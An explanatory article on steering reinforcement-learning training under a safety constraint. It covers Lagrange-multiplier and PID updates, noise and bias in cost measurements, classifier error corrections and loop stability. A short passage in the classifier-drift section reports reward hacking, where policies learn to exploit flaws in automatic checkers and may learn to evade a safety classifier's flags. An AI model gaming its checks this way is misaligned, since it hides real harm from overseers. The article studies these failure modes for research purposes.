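# Steering training with noisy safety measurements and the limits of fast reaction

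## How a safety measurement steers training

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts, a scoring rule returns a reward, and an optimiser makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy because it is effectively a rule for choosing actions or outputs. Reward alone does not limit harm. A robot rewarded only for reaching a goal may crash into whatever is in its way, and a chatbot rewarded only for helpfulness may explain how to pick a neighbour's lock.

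Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which scores unsafe behaviour, and sets a limit on its average. Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed this as the standard formal setting for safe exploration in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, and released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, to measure progress. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language models in *Safe RLHF*. They trained one model on human judgements of helpfulness to supply the reward and another on human judgements of harm to supply the cost.

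### The constrained problem

Write π for the policy, J(π) for its average reward, J_C(π) for its average cost and d for the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, state the problem as

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

In their robot tasks, the cost grows when the robot touches a hazard. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and typical cost limits are between 25 and 200 per episode. Other designers set the cost to 1 if the behaviour breaks a rule and 0 if it does not, so the average cost is the frequency of violations. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) choose this form in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* because it makes the limit easy to interpret. For example, d = 0.01 permits a one per cent rate of violations.

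The constraint applies to an average, so training can satisfy it even if a few episodes are very bad. Dai and colleagues first state a stricter requirement, that every response to every prompt be harmless. They use the average instead because the stricter requirement is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning.

The obvious way to train on both a reward and a cost is to multiply the cost by a fixed weight and subtract it from the reward. In the late 1980s, Platt and Barr's *Constrained Differential Optimization* pointed out that a small weight leaves the constraint violated, while a large one satisfies it quickly but traps the optimiser in a poor solution. Han's *Safety as a Budget* (2026) finds that developers of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, face much the same problem and choose a weight by training, evaluating and trying again.

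The alternative is to let the weight move during training. The Lagrangian, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, combines reward and constraint in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The quantity in brackets is the violation, the true average cost minus the limit. The weight λ is the multiplier. If the limit is 25 and the average cost is 30, the violation takes 2.5 points off the objective when λ = 0.5 and 10 points when λ = 2. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation". The multiplier rises while the cost is over the limit and can fall once the policy is safely under it. There is usually a value of λ, written λ*, at which the best policy has an average cost of exactly d. If the policy with the highest reward is already safe enough, λ* is zero.

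The term λd is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change which way the optimiser moves the policy. The limit d affects training only through λ, which depends on a measurement.

### One update

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, train simulated cars with a standard version of the method, and their training loop shows the usual order of events:

1. The current policy drives for 20,000 steps while the software records reward and cost.
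2. The software averages the cost of the completed episodes.
3. It compares that average with the limit, 25 in their experiments, and moves λ up or down.
4. An optimiser changes the policy, using the new λ to weigh cost against reward.

The cycle then repeats with the changed policy. Tetteh and Fleming use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for the last step of the cycle. PPO is a common algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy. Stooke and colleagues also use PPO, and they divide the whole objective by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier does not produce an oversized step. At λ = 3, reward has a weight of one quarter and cost three quarters. They set λ once per update, and each update contains several gradient steps on the policy, so an error in λ affects all of them.

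Step 2 uses an estimate of the true cost, J_C, because J_C is an average over everything the policy might do and the batch holds only a finite sample of what it did. Stooke and colleagues distinguish the two in their notation, writing the constraint with J_C and passing a sampled estimate to the rule that sets λ. The difference between the estimate and J_C is measurement noise, with standard deviation σ.

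With language models, a scoring model also stands in for human judgement. Dai and colleagues keep a moving average of their cost model's outputs and use it in place of the true cost. Han draws 32 responses per step, four for each of eight prompts, uses a scorer to estimate how likely each response is to be harmful or a refusal, and smooths the batch averages. On one set of harmless requests, the scorer's average refusal probability was 0.18, while the labelled rate was 0.02. As a result, the multiplier on refusals climbed to 2.8 over 80 steps, even though the policy was refusing only about 2% of such requests. Sampling noise changes from batch to batch and shrinks as the batch grows, but this error is a bias that would persist in a larger batch.

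### Integral, proportional and derivative feedback

Step 3 doesn't specify how λ should respond to the measurement. Control engineering has a standard answer, used in machines such as cruise control, which measures a car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver chose and adjusts the throttle. In constrained training, the measured cost corresponds to the car's speed, the limit to the chosen speed and λ to the throttle.

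A PID controller adds up three reactions. Integral feedback reacts to the running sum of past violations, proportional feedback to the latest violation, and derivative feedback to its latest change. Stooke and colleagues define all three for the multiplier. Let m_k be the measured average cost at update k. Their controller then computes:

- the current violation, as measured: Δ_k = m_k − d
- the running sum: I_k = max(0, I_{k−1} + Δ_k)
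- the latest rise in cost: D_k = max(0, m_k − m_{k−1})
- the multiplier: λ_k = max(0, K_I I_k + K_P Δ_k + K_D D_k)

The constants K_I, K_P and K_D, called gains, set how strongly the integral, proportional and derivative parts react. The derivative part ignores falls in cost, because Stooke and colleagues want it to resist increases without hindering decreases. They also smooth the inputs to the proportional and derivative parts to cope with noisy estimates.

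An example over a few rounds shows how differently the parts behave. The limit is 25, the gains are K_I = 0.01, K_P = 0.05 and K_D = 0.05, and the running sum is 100 after earlier training. The measured cost before the first row was 25, equal to the limit.

| Update | Measured cost | Violation Δ | Running sum I | Rise D | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 35 | 10 | 110 | 10 | 2.10 |
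| 3 | 30 | 5 | 115 | 0 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 20 | −5 | 110 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 110 | 5 | 1.35 |

At update 2 the multiplier λ more than doubles. The proportional and derivative parts each add 0.50, while the integral part adds only 0.10. By update 5 the measured cost is back at its starting value of 25, but λ is 0.35 higher than it was at the start. Of this increase, 0.10 comes from earlier violations still in the running sum, and 0.25 comes from the derivative part, which responded to a rise in cost from 20 to 25 even though the cost stayed within the limit.

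The ordinary way of updating the multiplier uses only the first kind of feedback. Training seeks the policy that makes L as large as possible and the multiplier that makes it as small as possible. The slope of L with respect to λ is minus the violation, so a small step downhill adds a multiple of the violation to λ:

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + K_I(m_k − d)).

(The usual name is multiplier ascent, because many authors write the problem with the signs reversed.) Apply the rule repeatedly from a starting value λ_0, assume for the moment that λ never hits zero, and the result is

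λ_k = λ_0 + K_I × (the sum of all measured violations so far).

This rule is integral feedback. Setting K_P and K_D to zero in the controller of Stooke and colleagues gives the same rule, apart from a shift of one in the numbering of updates. Platt and Barr had already written it for neural networks as a differential equation in which λ grows at a rate equal to the value of the constraint. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) point out in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* that the multiplier therefore depends on the whole history of violations. After a long period over the limit, the multiplier is large and takes time to come down, which is one reason such loops can oscillate. Dai and colleagues use a variant that updates the logarithm of λ instead of λ, which keeps the multiplier above zero.

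The running sum also explains a guarantee in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), which trains its policies with a rule of this kind and a cap on λ. A persistent excess in the measured cost would keep pushing the sum up, so if λ stays below its cap, the average excess over N updates is at most a constant divided by N. The proof does not require the policy to converge. However, the guarantee covers only the measured cost, which comes from a window of recent episodes, and it would hold even if that measurement were badly wrong.

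The controller usually needs the integral part. When the cost holds steady at the limit, the violation and its change are both zero, so the proportional and derivative parts contribute nothing, and only the integral part's running sum can hold λ at a positive λ*. The other two parts are optional, but they are also used outside simulated robotics. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) uses a PID rule to train customer-service language models that must keep the compensation they offer within a budget. The rule takes the current average cost as its input.

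### A loop with one variable

Each update of the policy changes the cost, the cost changes λ, and λ changes the next update. Stooke and colleagues write the policy's part in this loop as an unknown nonlinear function of the model's parameters and λ. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses two linked equations, one for the cost and one for its rate of change, and puts everything unknown into a single term. Neither description permits much arithmetic, because neither says what the unknown function is. A cruder model with one variable does. Call it the reference loop:

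x_{k+1} = (1 − a)x_k − b(λ_k − λ*).

Here x_k is the true violation at update k, which is positive when the average cost is over the limit and negative when it is under. λ_k is the multiplier used in that update, and λ* is the multiplier at which the violation would settle at zero.

The number b is how much one extra unit of multiplier lowers the violation by the next update. It is positive because a higher multiplier makes the optimiser put more weight on reducing cost. Sohrabi and colleagues make the same assumption when they treat multiplier updates as a control problem.

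The number a is the rate at which the policy settles. When λ is fixed, the violation approaches −(b/a)(λ − λ*), and each update closes a fraction a of the remaining gap. Real policies also adjust gradually, because each update only partly optimises the policy for the current multiplier.

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.1, the values for all later examples, a multiplier λ one unit too low eventually produces a violation of 2. The policy adjusts slowly. If λ is exactly right but the violation starts at 10, the violation is still about 6 after ten updates and about 1 after forty-five.

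The controller does not receive x_k. It receives

x_k + n_k,

where n_k is the noise: a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, drawn afresh at each update and independent of earlier errors. In the notation of the PID rule, this sum is Δ_k. The noise appears nowhere in the equation for x. It can reach the true cost only through λ, so a fixed multiplier would keep the noise out of training altogether, at the price of never correcting anything. The gains determine how much of it gets in.

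The reference loop is a simplified model, so its numbers illustrate a mechanism rather than forecast the results of a particular training run. It lets the multiplier go below zero, which a real multiplier cannot do, however far the cost drops. It treats a, b and λ* as constants, but Stooke and colleagues note that the upward pressure on cost from reward-learning can shift during training, and λ* moves with it. It also assumes a linear response to λ, which can hold only over a small range. Its noise has no bias of the kind Han found and affects only the measurement. In practice, the same batch usually supplies the policy's gradient too, so an unlucky sample can distort both at once.

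Even so, the model is enough to show why a quick reaction is risky. Suppose the true cost is at the limit, with λ at λ*, and the measurement noise is σ = 2. The next batch has a measured cost 4 above the limit. A proportional reaction with K_P = 1 raises the multiplier by 4, which lowers the next violation by 0.4.

If the cost really has jumped by 4, this reaction reduces the violation at the next update to 3.4, compared with 3.8 with no reaction. But the jump may be only noise in the batch. If the noise follows a bell curve, an overestimate this large occurs about once in 44 updates. When the jump is only noise, the true violation is zero, and the same reaction pushes the cost 0.4 below the limit, giving up reward unnecessarily. The controller receives a measurement of 4 in both cases. A second batch would help to tell them apart, but if the jump was real, waiting for it leaves the cost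 3.8 above the limit at the next update.

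## How noisy the measurements are

The noise level σ = 2 in the reference loop was an assumption. In real training, σ depends on how many episodes or outputs each update samples and how much those vary. Some errors, like the bias in Han's refusal scores, are not noise.

### Sampled episode costs

Let S be the standard deviation of cost from one episode to the next. If a batch holds n independent episodes, their average has standard deviation

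σ = S/√n.

This quantity is the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting it with every average score in a language model evaluation, and the same formula applies to episode costs. Halving σ requires four times as many episodes.

A batch can have many steps but few episodes. Tetteh and Fleming collect 20,000 steps per update, but each episode of their race-car task lasts 1,000 steps, so an update uses only 20 episodes. The steps within an episode aren't independent measurements, because a car stuck against a barrier can incur cost for many steps in a row.

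Costs can also be very uneven. On the hardest of three traffic settings, Tetteh and Fleming tested ten policies trained with the standard method for 50 episodes each. About 61% of the episodes stayed within the limit of 25, while 32% cost more than 100. Those two figures alone imply that S is at least 34. A batch of 20 such episodes would then have σ of at least 7.6, almost a third of the limit. (The figures pool ten policies, so the episodes of any single policy may vary less.)

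Rare disasters make matters worse. Suppose 19 episodes in 20 cost 15 and the other one costs 215. The true average is 25, exactly at the limit, and σ for a batch of 20 is 9.7. The measured cost depends almost entirely on how many disasters happen to fall in the batch:

| Disasters in the batch | Share of batches | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 15 |
| 1 | 38% | 25 |
| 2 | 19% | 35 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 45 or more |

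In more than a third of batches, the policy's measured cost is 10 below the limit. These batches also look the most precise. Every episode in them has a cost of 15, so estimating S from the batch gives a standard error of zero.

One remedy is to average over more than one update. Tetteh and Fleming report training costs averaged over the last 100 completed episodes, or about five updates' worth in the race-car task. In the example above, this would cut σ from 9.7 to 4.4, but like all smoothing it would add some delay, because the oldest episodes would come from a policy four updates old.

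### Flag rates

With language models, the measurement is often a flag rate, the share of sampled outputs that a classifier marks as unsafe. Each output counts as 1 or 0, so the standard error depends only on the true rate p and the number of outputs n:

σ = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If the true rate is 2% and a batch has 500 outputs, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.02 × 0.98/500) = 0.0063, or about 0.63 percentage points. A batch contains ten flags on average, but counts from 4 to 16 are unremarkable, so the measured rate can easily fall between 0.8% and 3.2%.

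For rare behaviour, the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of flags. Ten expected flags give an error of about 32% of the rate, regardless of the number of outputs. At a true rate of 0.1%, a batch of 500 contains half a flag on average, and 61% of batches contain none. For those batches, the standard error formula gives zero, which is wrong. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using such error bars for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points, and when flags are rare, even 500 outputs are too few for them.

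*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) ran into the same difficulty with extremist content, where the counts of unsafe outputs from three earlier GPT-5 models were all zero. The paper uses Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half a flagged output and half an unflagged one to the counts, so zero flags in 500 outputs gives an estimated rate of 0.1%.

Training batches can be much smaller than 500. Han's 32 responses per step would give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points at a true rate of 2%. Even that figure assumes the responses are independent, but each group of four shares a prompt.

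### Outputs that share a prompt

Two answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. If one answer to a question about explosives is unsafe, the next probably is too, so the second answer adds less information than an answer to a new prompt would. Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size. For n outputs, with m per prompt, it is

n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between outputs that share a prompt. It is zero if they are no more alike than outputs for different prompts and one if they always agree.

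Suppose the 500 outputs come from 125 prompts with four outputs each, and r is 0.5. Then n_eff is 500/2.5 = 200, and the standard error at a 2% rate rises from 0.63 to 0.99 percentage points.

Correlations this large occur in practice. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had a small language model answer 24,998 mathematics prompts eight times each and recorded which answers an automatic checker graded wrongly. The checker's mistakes on answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53, so eight answers gave as much information about its error rate as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was strong for answers containing fractions or square roots and near zero for answers with units. Xin notes that some of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the prompt rather than the form of the answer, but the cause doesn't affect the standard error of an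 average.

Miller found a similar effect in a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Miller also calculated how much repeated sampling reduces the variance when difficulty is spread evenly from questions nobody gets right to questions everybody does. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers cuts it by more than two thirds.

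New prompts therefore usually improve the measurement more than extra answers to old ones. Some training methods need several answers per prompt, though. Group relative policy optimisation, which Girgis and colleagues adapt to constraints, scores each output against others for the same prompt. A batch of the same size then covers fewer prompts, so it measures the flag rate less precisely.

### Stale outputs

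A measurement can also be late. Many systems for training language models are asynchronous, meaning that some machines generate outputs while others update the policy, so the policy has changed by the time an output reaches the trainer. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, define policy lag as the number of updates between the policy version that wrote an output and the version that trains on it, averaged over the output's tokens (words or pieces of words). They split this lag into updates made while the model is still writing the output, which can be several if the output is long, and any made while the finished output waits in a queue.

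Grouping responses by prompt adds to the wait. In the system that *Li²SAO* (2026) describes, the trainer can't use a response that finishes early until the other seven responses to the same prompt are finished.

A policy can still learn from old outputs. *COPC* (2026) reports that its method for correcting stale data keeps its advantage even when the data are 64 steps old. But when Li and colleagues varied the maximum lag, higher maximums slowed early learning, most clearly at eight updates.

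When a safety controller uses old outputs, it measures an old policy. In the earlier reference-loop case where the multiplier is exactly right and the violation starts at 10, the true violation falls to 6.6 after eight updates, but a measurement made from outputs eight updates old still averages 10. Collecting more of those outputs makes the measurement more precise but doesn't move its average closer to 6.6.

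Discarding the oldest outputs can also distort the sample. Li and colleagues warn that rejecting outputs by age alone tilts training towards shorter, easier problems, because long outputs accumulate the most lag. If long outputs are unsafe more often, the measured flag rate will be too low.

### Classifier errors

So far every flag has been correct. Now suppose that a share p of outputs is truly unsafe, and that the classifier flags a share s of those. This share is its sensitivity. It also wrongly flags a share f of the safe outputs, its false-positive rate. Adding up the two kinds of flag gives the observed rate q:

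q = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 1%, and 0.5% of outputs are unsafe. Out of 10,000 outputs, it flags 40 of the 50 unsafe ones and about 100 of the 9,950 safe ones. The observed rate is about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate, and 71% of the flags are false.

If the limit on the flag rate is 1%, the multiplier will keep rising even though well under 1% of this policy's outputs are actually unsafe. A policy with no unsafe outputs would still have a flag rate of 1%. Training can meet the limit only by removing every unsafe output or by changing harmless outputs until the classifier stops flagging them.

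The measured rate can also be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge's raw rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. For the classifier above, the switch happens at a true rate of 4.8%, and a true rate of 10% would be measured as 8.9%.

Averaging reduces noise because independent errors partly cancel, but it can't remove this bias, which has the same sign in every batch. Increasing the sample from 500 outputs to 50,000 cuts the standard error of the observed rate from 0.52 percentage points to 0.05, but the observed rate is still 0.9 points too high. Integral feedback has the same weakness, because random errors tend to cancel in the running sum while the constant excess of 0.9 points is added at every update.

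### Correcting the rate with human labels

If s and f are known, the equation for q can be turned around:

p = (q − f)/(s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction from 1978, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language models that act as judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction's statistical properties in the same setting. In the example, the correction gives (1.395% − 1%)/0.79 = 0.5%, which is the true rate.

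The correction removes the bias but increases the noise. Dividing by 0.79 divides the sampling error by 0.79 too, so the standard error with 500 outputs rises from 0.52 to 0.66 percentage points. With a perfect classifier, the standard error would have been 0.32 points. About one batch in six would have a corrected rate below zero.

In practice nobody knows s and f exactly. Someone has to estimate them from a calibration sample, a set of outputs with both human labels and classifier flags. With m₀ safe and m₁ unsafe outputs in that sample, the variance that Lee and colleagues derive is, in the notation used here,

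[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)².

The first term comes from the batch and the other two from calibration. If people have labelled 500 safe outputs and 100 unsafe ones, the standard error becomes 0.87 percentage points. Even with an unlimited number of outputs to classify, it would be 0.56 points, more than the 0.5% rate the correction is meant to estimate. Nearly all of that comes from uncertainty about f, so when violations are rare, most of the labelling effort should go to safe outputs. An allocation rule from the same paper gives about 16 safe outputs for each unsafe one in this example.

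Real calibration samples can be even smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction using a false-positive rate estimated from 94 negative examples, three of which the classifier got wrong. The estimate of f is therefore 3.2%, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points.

A further problem arises when a controller reuses one calibration sample at every update. The sampling error is then the same each time, so it acts as a bias in the control loop rather than as noise.

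Lee and colleagues compare their method with the simplest alternative, having people label a random sample of outputs without using the classifier. The corrected rate has the lower variance only if the judge is accurate enough and the true rate is not too near zero or one. None of the seven model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, met this condition, although the strongest came close. A cheaper judge did meet it on an easier benchmark. The classifier in the running example falls far short of it. With 500 random human labels, the standard error would be 0.32 percentage points, against 0.56 for calibration with unlimited machine flags. The advantage of calibration is that one sample can be reused for hundreds of updates if s and f do not change, while the random labels measure only one policy.

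Prediction-powered inference combines the two sources. A classifier scores many outputs, people label a few, and the labelled few show how far off the classifier is. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

w × (average classifier score on unlabelled outputs) + average of (human label − w × classifier score) on labelled outputs,

where w sets how much to rely on the classifier. Suppose w is 1 and the classifier flags 3% of the unlabelled outputs. In the labelled sample it flags 4%, but people find only 2% unsafe. The estimate is 3% − 2% = 1%.

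For any fixed w, the estimate is unbiased even if the classifier is biased, and a good choice of w makes its variance no larger than that of an estimate from the human labels alone. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) measures the benefit by how many human labels would be needed, without the classifier, to match the combined estimate's precision. In the running example, with the best w and unlimited machine flags, 500 human labels give an estimate as precise as about 650 would alone. The gain is modest because most of the classifier's flags are false.

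### How the errors change during training

Training changes the outputs, and a classifier's error rates depend on what it is given. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four open safety classifiers on 100 responses, half of them harmful. They then had a language model rewrite the responses in other styles. Human annotators gave the rewritten versions almost exactly the same labels as the originals, but the classifiers did not. The storytelling style had the largest effect:

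| Classifier | Unsafe missed, original | Unsafe missed, storytelling | Safe flagged, original | Safe flagged, storytelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Each figure comes from about 50 responses, so differences of a few points mean little. But if WildGuard's figures held for a policy with a true unsafe rate of 2%, a drift into storytelling would lower its flag rate from 13.7% to 7.6% with no change in safety, and the controller would relax the multiplier.

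Drift can also raise the flag rate. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a safety method that made a model discuss topics it had previously refused. LLaMA Guard then flagged more of the model's outputs in some tests. The paper attributes this increase partly to the change of style rather than to real harm.

These shifts are accidental, but training also rewards a policy for exploiting the classifier's mistakes, because avoiding flags raises its objective. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, mostly for mathematics and code. Random errors mainly slow learning. Errors tied to some feature of the output are more dangerous, since the policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature. In one experiment, a checker wrongly rejected correct answers in English, and the policy learned to answer in Chinese.

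Accuracy measured before training can therefore be a poor guide. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, though that comparison did not involve training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model graded medical answers against a list of criteria during training, and stronger judges rechecked its grades. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of newly credited criteria that had been credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% over the run. In constrained training, the policy gains from undetected harm rather than from undeserved credit as in these studies, so the natural worry is that sensitivity will fall.

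The available corrections remain valid under different kinds of change. Lee and colleagues simulate a case where the true rate differs between the calibration sample and the outputs under test, while s and f stay the same. The Rogan–Gladen correction remains unbiased in this case, but prediction-powered inference with old labels becomes biased. That favours Rogan–Gladen in constrained training, which is meant to change the true rate.

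But s and f may change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies judges that are calibrated on one model and reused on another. The resulting bias grows as s − f shrinks. For one judge grading biology answers, s − f was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. In a real comparison of two models, using a shared calibration led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. A policy late in training may differ from its starting point as much as two models differ from each other, so a calibration sample from the first update is weak evidence of s and f at the last.

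Collecting fresh human labels on the current policy's responses solves the problem but takes time at every check. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a quicker warning sign, the gap between two judges' grades. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same responses. A constant bias in either judge doesn't change the gap, so a widening gap suggests drift. This method would miss any error that both judges come to share.

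### A vision–language score in the multiplier update

Tetteh and Fleming tried to give the controller earlier information. Driving simulators usually register a safety violation only when the car hits something. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a sentence, to compare each frame with descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". If the score rose before collisions, it could warn the controller in advance.

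The scores entered training in two places. A score for safe-looking frames added a small bonus to the reward. A score for dangerous-looking frames, averaged over all the episodes in an update, entered the rule for λ. In place of the measured violation m_k − d, the rule used

(m_k − d) + 0.01 × (v_k − 0.5),

where v_k is the average danger score, between 0 and 1.

The added term had almost no effect. Across 8,572 updates in 189 runs, it never exceeded 0.005, while the measured violation had a median size of 15.2. It never reversed the sign of a nonzero violation. When Tetteh and Fleming replayed the updates without it, λ changed by at most 0.00036. The sampling error of a 20-episode average can be a thousand times larger than the term.

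A larger weight would not have provided a warning either, because averaging over an update discards the order of events. The average is the same whether the score rises before a crash or after it, even if the score detects crashes perfectly. If the average score rises in proportion to cost, adding it has the same effect as slightly changing the limit. In the race-car runs, that change was about 0.001.

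The frame-by-frame scores were no help in predicting collisions on the race-car task. Tetteh and Fleming took frames without contact and tested whether the scores were higher when a collision followed within 1 to 40 steps. They measured the chance that a frame from shortly before a collision outscores another frame, where 50% means the score carries no information. All 96 results, covering several scores, time spans and two policies, fell between 15% and 50%. The danger score was, if anything, lower before a collision. They did not run this test on the traffic simulator.

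Safety improved only in the hardest traffic setting, where the share of episodes with a cost above 100 fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. That share rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest setting and barely changed in the middle one. The improvement can't have come through λ, so the main remaining difference between the methods is the reward bonus. Part of the improvement may come from cars doing less, since 29% of the new policies' episodes had no cost and little reward, compared with 5% under the standard method. Training runs also vary a good deal by chance. Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of policies with the same settings, and on the four random seeds both sets shared, the share of episodes with a cost above 100 differed by 11.5 percentage points, almost as much as the 12.2-point improvement.

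## Integral feedback: averaging noise at the price of slow correction

The ordinary multiplier rule uses a running sum, in which independent errors partly cancel while a real violation keeps adding up. Suppose the true cost is 1 above the limit at every update and σ = 2. After N updates, the violation has added N to the sum, and the errors have typically shifted it up or down by about 2√N. The two contributions are about equal after 4 updates, but after 100 updates the violation contributes 100 and the errors about 20.

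The same sum makes the rule slow. The measured violations must add up to 1/K_I before λ rises by 1. With K_I = 0.01, that total is 100, which could be ten updates at 10 over the limit or a hundred updates at 1 over. With a larger gain, λ rises by the same amount after less total violation, but every error also gets more weight and the loop is more likely to oscillate.

### Platt and Barr's oscillator

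Platt and Barr explained the oscillation with an equation from mechanics. They treated training as continuous motion rather than a series of separate updates. Let θ be the model's parameters, f the quantity training minimises (here, the negative of the reward) and g the violation. A prime marks a rate of change over time, and ∇ marks the direction of steepest increase. With K_I as the gain, multiplier ascent is

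θ′ = −∇f − λ∇g

λ′ = K_I g.

Differentiating the first equation gives the acceleration of θ, which contains λ′. Replacing λ′ with K_I g then gives

θ″ + Aθ′ + K_I g∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The first term is inertia and the second is friction, which depends on how strongly f and g curve. The third is the spring force, which pulls the parameters towards the constraint. The gain K_I appears only in the third term, so raising it stiffens the spring without adding friction.

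Platt and Barr also track an energy, ½|θ′|² + ½K_I g². It changes at the rate −θ′·Aθ′, so only friction can remove it. If A is positive definite, there is friction in every direction, so the motion dies out and the constraint ends up satisfied. Without enough friction, the oscillation can continue indefinitely. In one of their tests, the network had to recover a pattern of on and off values from a noisy signal. The objective f was linear and so had no curvature, and the basic method oscillated without damping until they added a quadratic penalty on the constraint.

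The effect also shows up in hardware. *Analog Circuits for Constrained Optimization* describes an electronic circuit that uses the same method to make one voltage match another. With stronger constraint forces, the voltage overshot its target and oscillated around it before settling.

The reference loop has the same structure. In continuous time it becomes

x″ + ax′ + bK_I x = 0,

with friction a and spring stiffness bK_I. It oscillates if K_I is above a²/(4b), which is only 0.00625 for the values used here.

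The equation λ′ = K_I g also explains the timing. The multiplier rises for as long as the cost is over the limit, so it peaks only when the cost returns to the limit. The penalty is then strongest even though the violation is zero, and it pushes the cost below the limit. The multiplier then falls until the cost climbs back to the limit, when the penalty is weakest. In a regular oscillation, λ therefore lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues show this pattern in a simulated four-legged robot with a cost limit of 200, where the two curves are 90 degrees out of phase throughout training.

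### The stability limit and the noise

Real training has separate updates, and this adds a hazard that the smooth equation lacks. Leave out the floor at zero for now and let the measurement from one update set the multiplier for the next:

λ_{k+1} = λ_k + K_I(x_k + n_k).

Substituting this into the reference loop removes λ and leaves an equation for the violation alone:

x_{k+1} = (2 − a)x_k − (1 − a + bK_I)x_{k−1} − bK_I n_{k−1}.

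Without noise, an oscillating solution changes in size by a factor of √(1 − a + bK_I) at each update. The policy's own settling contributes −a, which shrinks the swings. The term bK_I enlarges them, because each correction responds to a violation that has already changed. The swings die out only if bK_I is less than a, so the loop is stable only for

K_I < a/b = 0.5.

With noise, the violation never settles completely. The standard variance formula for a series in which each value depends on the previous two gives

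Var(x) = σ² · bK_I(2 − a + bK_I) / [(a − bK_I)(4 − 2a + bK_I)].

When a and bK_I are small, this is close to

Var(x) ≈ (σ²/2) · K_I / (a/b − K_I).

The denominator shrinks to zero as the gain approaches the stability limit, so the variance grows without bound. At small gains, the standard deviation grows roughly as the square root of K_I.

The table below compares this noise with the speed of correction. The last three columns are for a noise-free case in which λ* suddenly rises by 1, as it might when training finds a more rewarding but riskier strategy. If λ never moved, the violation would approach 2.

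| K_I | Std. dev. of violation | Std. dev. of multiplier | Peak violation | Updates until back at the limit | Updates for swings to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10σ | 0.06σ | 1.37 | 158 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 0.35σ | 0.39σ | 0.76 | 32 | 34 |
| 0.2 | 0.58σ | 0.85σ | 0.61 | 22 | 46 |
| 0.4 | 1.42σ | 2.87σ | 0.48 | 16 | 138 |

Raising K_I from 0.01 to 0.4 cuts the peak violation by a factor of about 3 but multiplies the noise in the true cost by 14. At K_I = 0.1 and σ = 2, noise alone moves the violation by about 0.7, nearly as much as the peak of 0.76 after the jump. Above K_I = 0.33, the true cost varies more than the measurement error that causes the variation.

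The last column is less intuitive. A higher gain returns the cost to the limit sooner, but the cost then oscillates around the limit for longer. Platt and Barr had also noticed that a stronger constraint brought faster oscillations and slower convergence.

The stability limit of 0.5 depends heavily on timing. In Tetteh and Fleming's training loop, λ moves before the policy does, so each measurement takes effect one update sooner. Using this order in the reference loop raises the limit to 39. The standard deviation stays at 0.10σ at K_I = 0.01, but it falls from 0.35σ to 0.32σ at 0.1 and from 1.42σ to 0.64σ at 0.4. If the measured outputs are eight updates older than the table assumes, the limit drops from 0.5 to about 0.06, and a gain of 0.1 becomes unstable.

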